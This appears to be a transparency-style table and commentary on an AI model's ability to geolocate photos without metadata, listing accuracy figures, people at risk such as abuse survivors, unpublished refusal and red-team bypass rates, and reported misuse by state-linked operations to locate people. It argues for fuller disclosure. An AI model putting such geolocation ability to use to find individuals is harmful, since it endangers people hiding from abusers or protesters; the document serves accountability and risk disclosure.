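| Ability | Works out where someone took a photo from what it shows, even if the file has no location data |
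| Origin | Anthropic credits better world knowledge and vision; not published: whether any training task rewarded locating photos |
| Accuracy | 23.1% of 6,000 Flickr photos within 1 km, with a median error of 47.2 km and no tools |
| Accuracy on private homes | Not published; the test should include web search and cropping |
| Other available tools | The open-weight Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the same photos within 1 km; no test of people on these photos |
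| People at risk | Anyone hiding from a violent partner, protesters, and people who appear in photos that others post |
| Safeguards | Not published: how precise an answer the public can get about a home, and how often the model refuses |
| Ways around the safeguards | Not published: how often testers succeeded; their exact prompts should stay private |
| Reason for the decision | Not published: why the lab chose open release, a gate or vaguer answers, and what result would change its mind |
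| Known misuse | Several state-linked operations used Claude to try to locate people; not published: any count of stalking cases |
| Advice to the public | Deleting the GPS tag is not enough; a window view or a shop sign can reveal the place |
| Contact | Not published: an address where victims, shelters and police can report a case and get a reply |

Anthropic could probably fill in most of the gaps from records it already has. It must know which tasks it trained the model on, and it could measure refusals in an afternoon. Measuring accuracy on private homes would take longer, because the company would need volunteers willing to let strangers look for their houses. The count of stalking cases would always be too low, since most victims never learn how the stalker found them, and the lab should say so next to the number.
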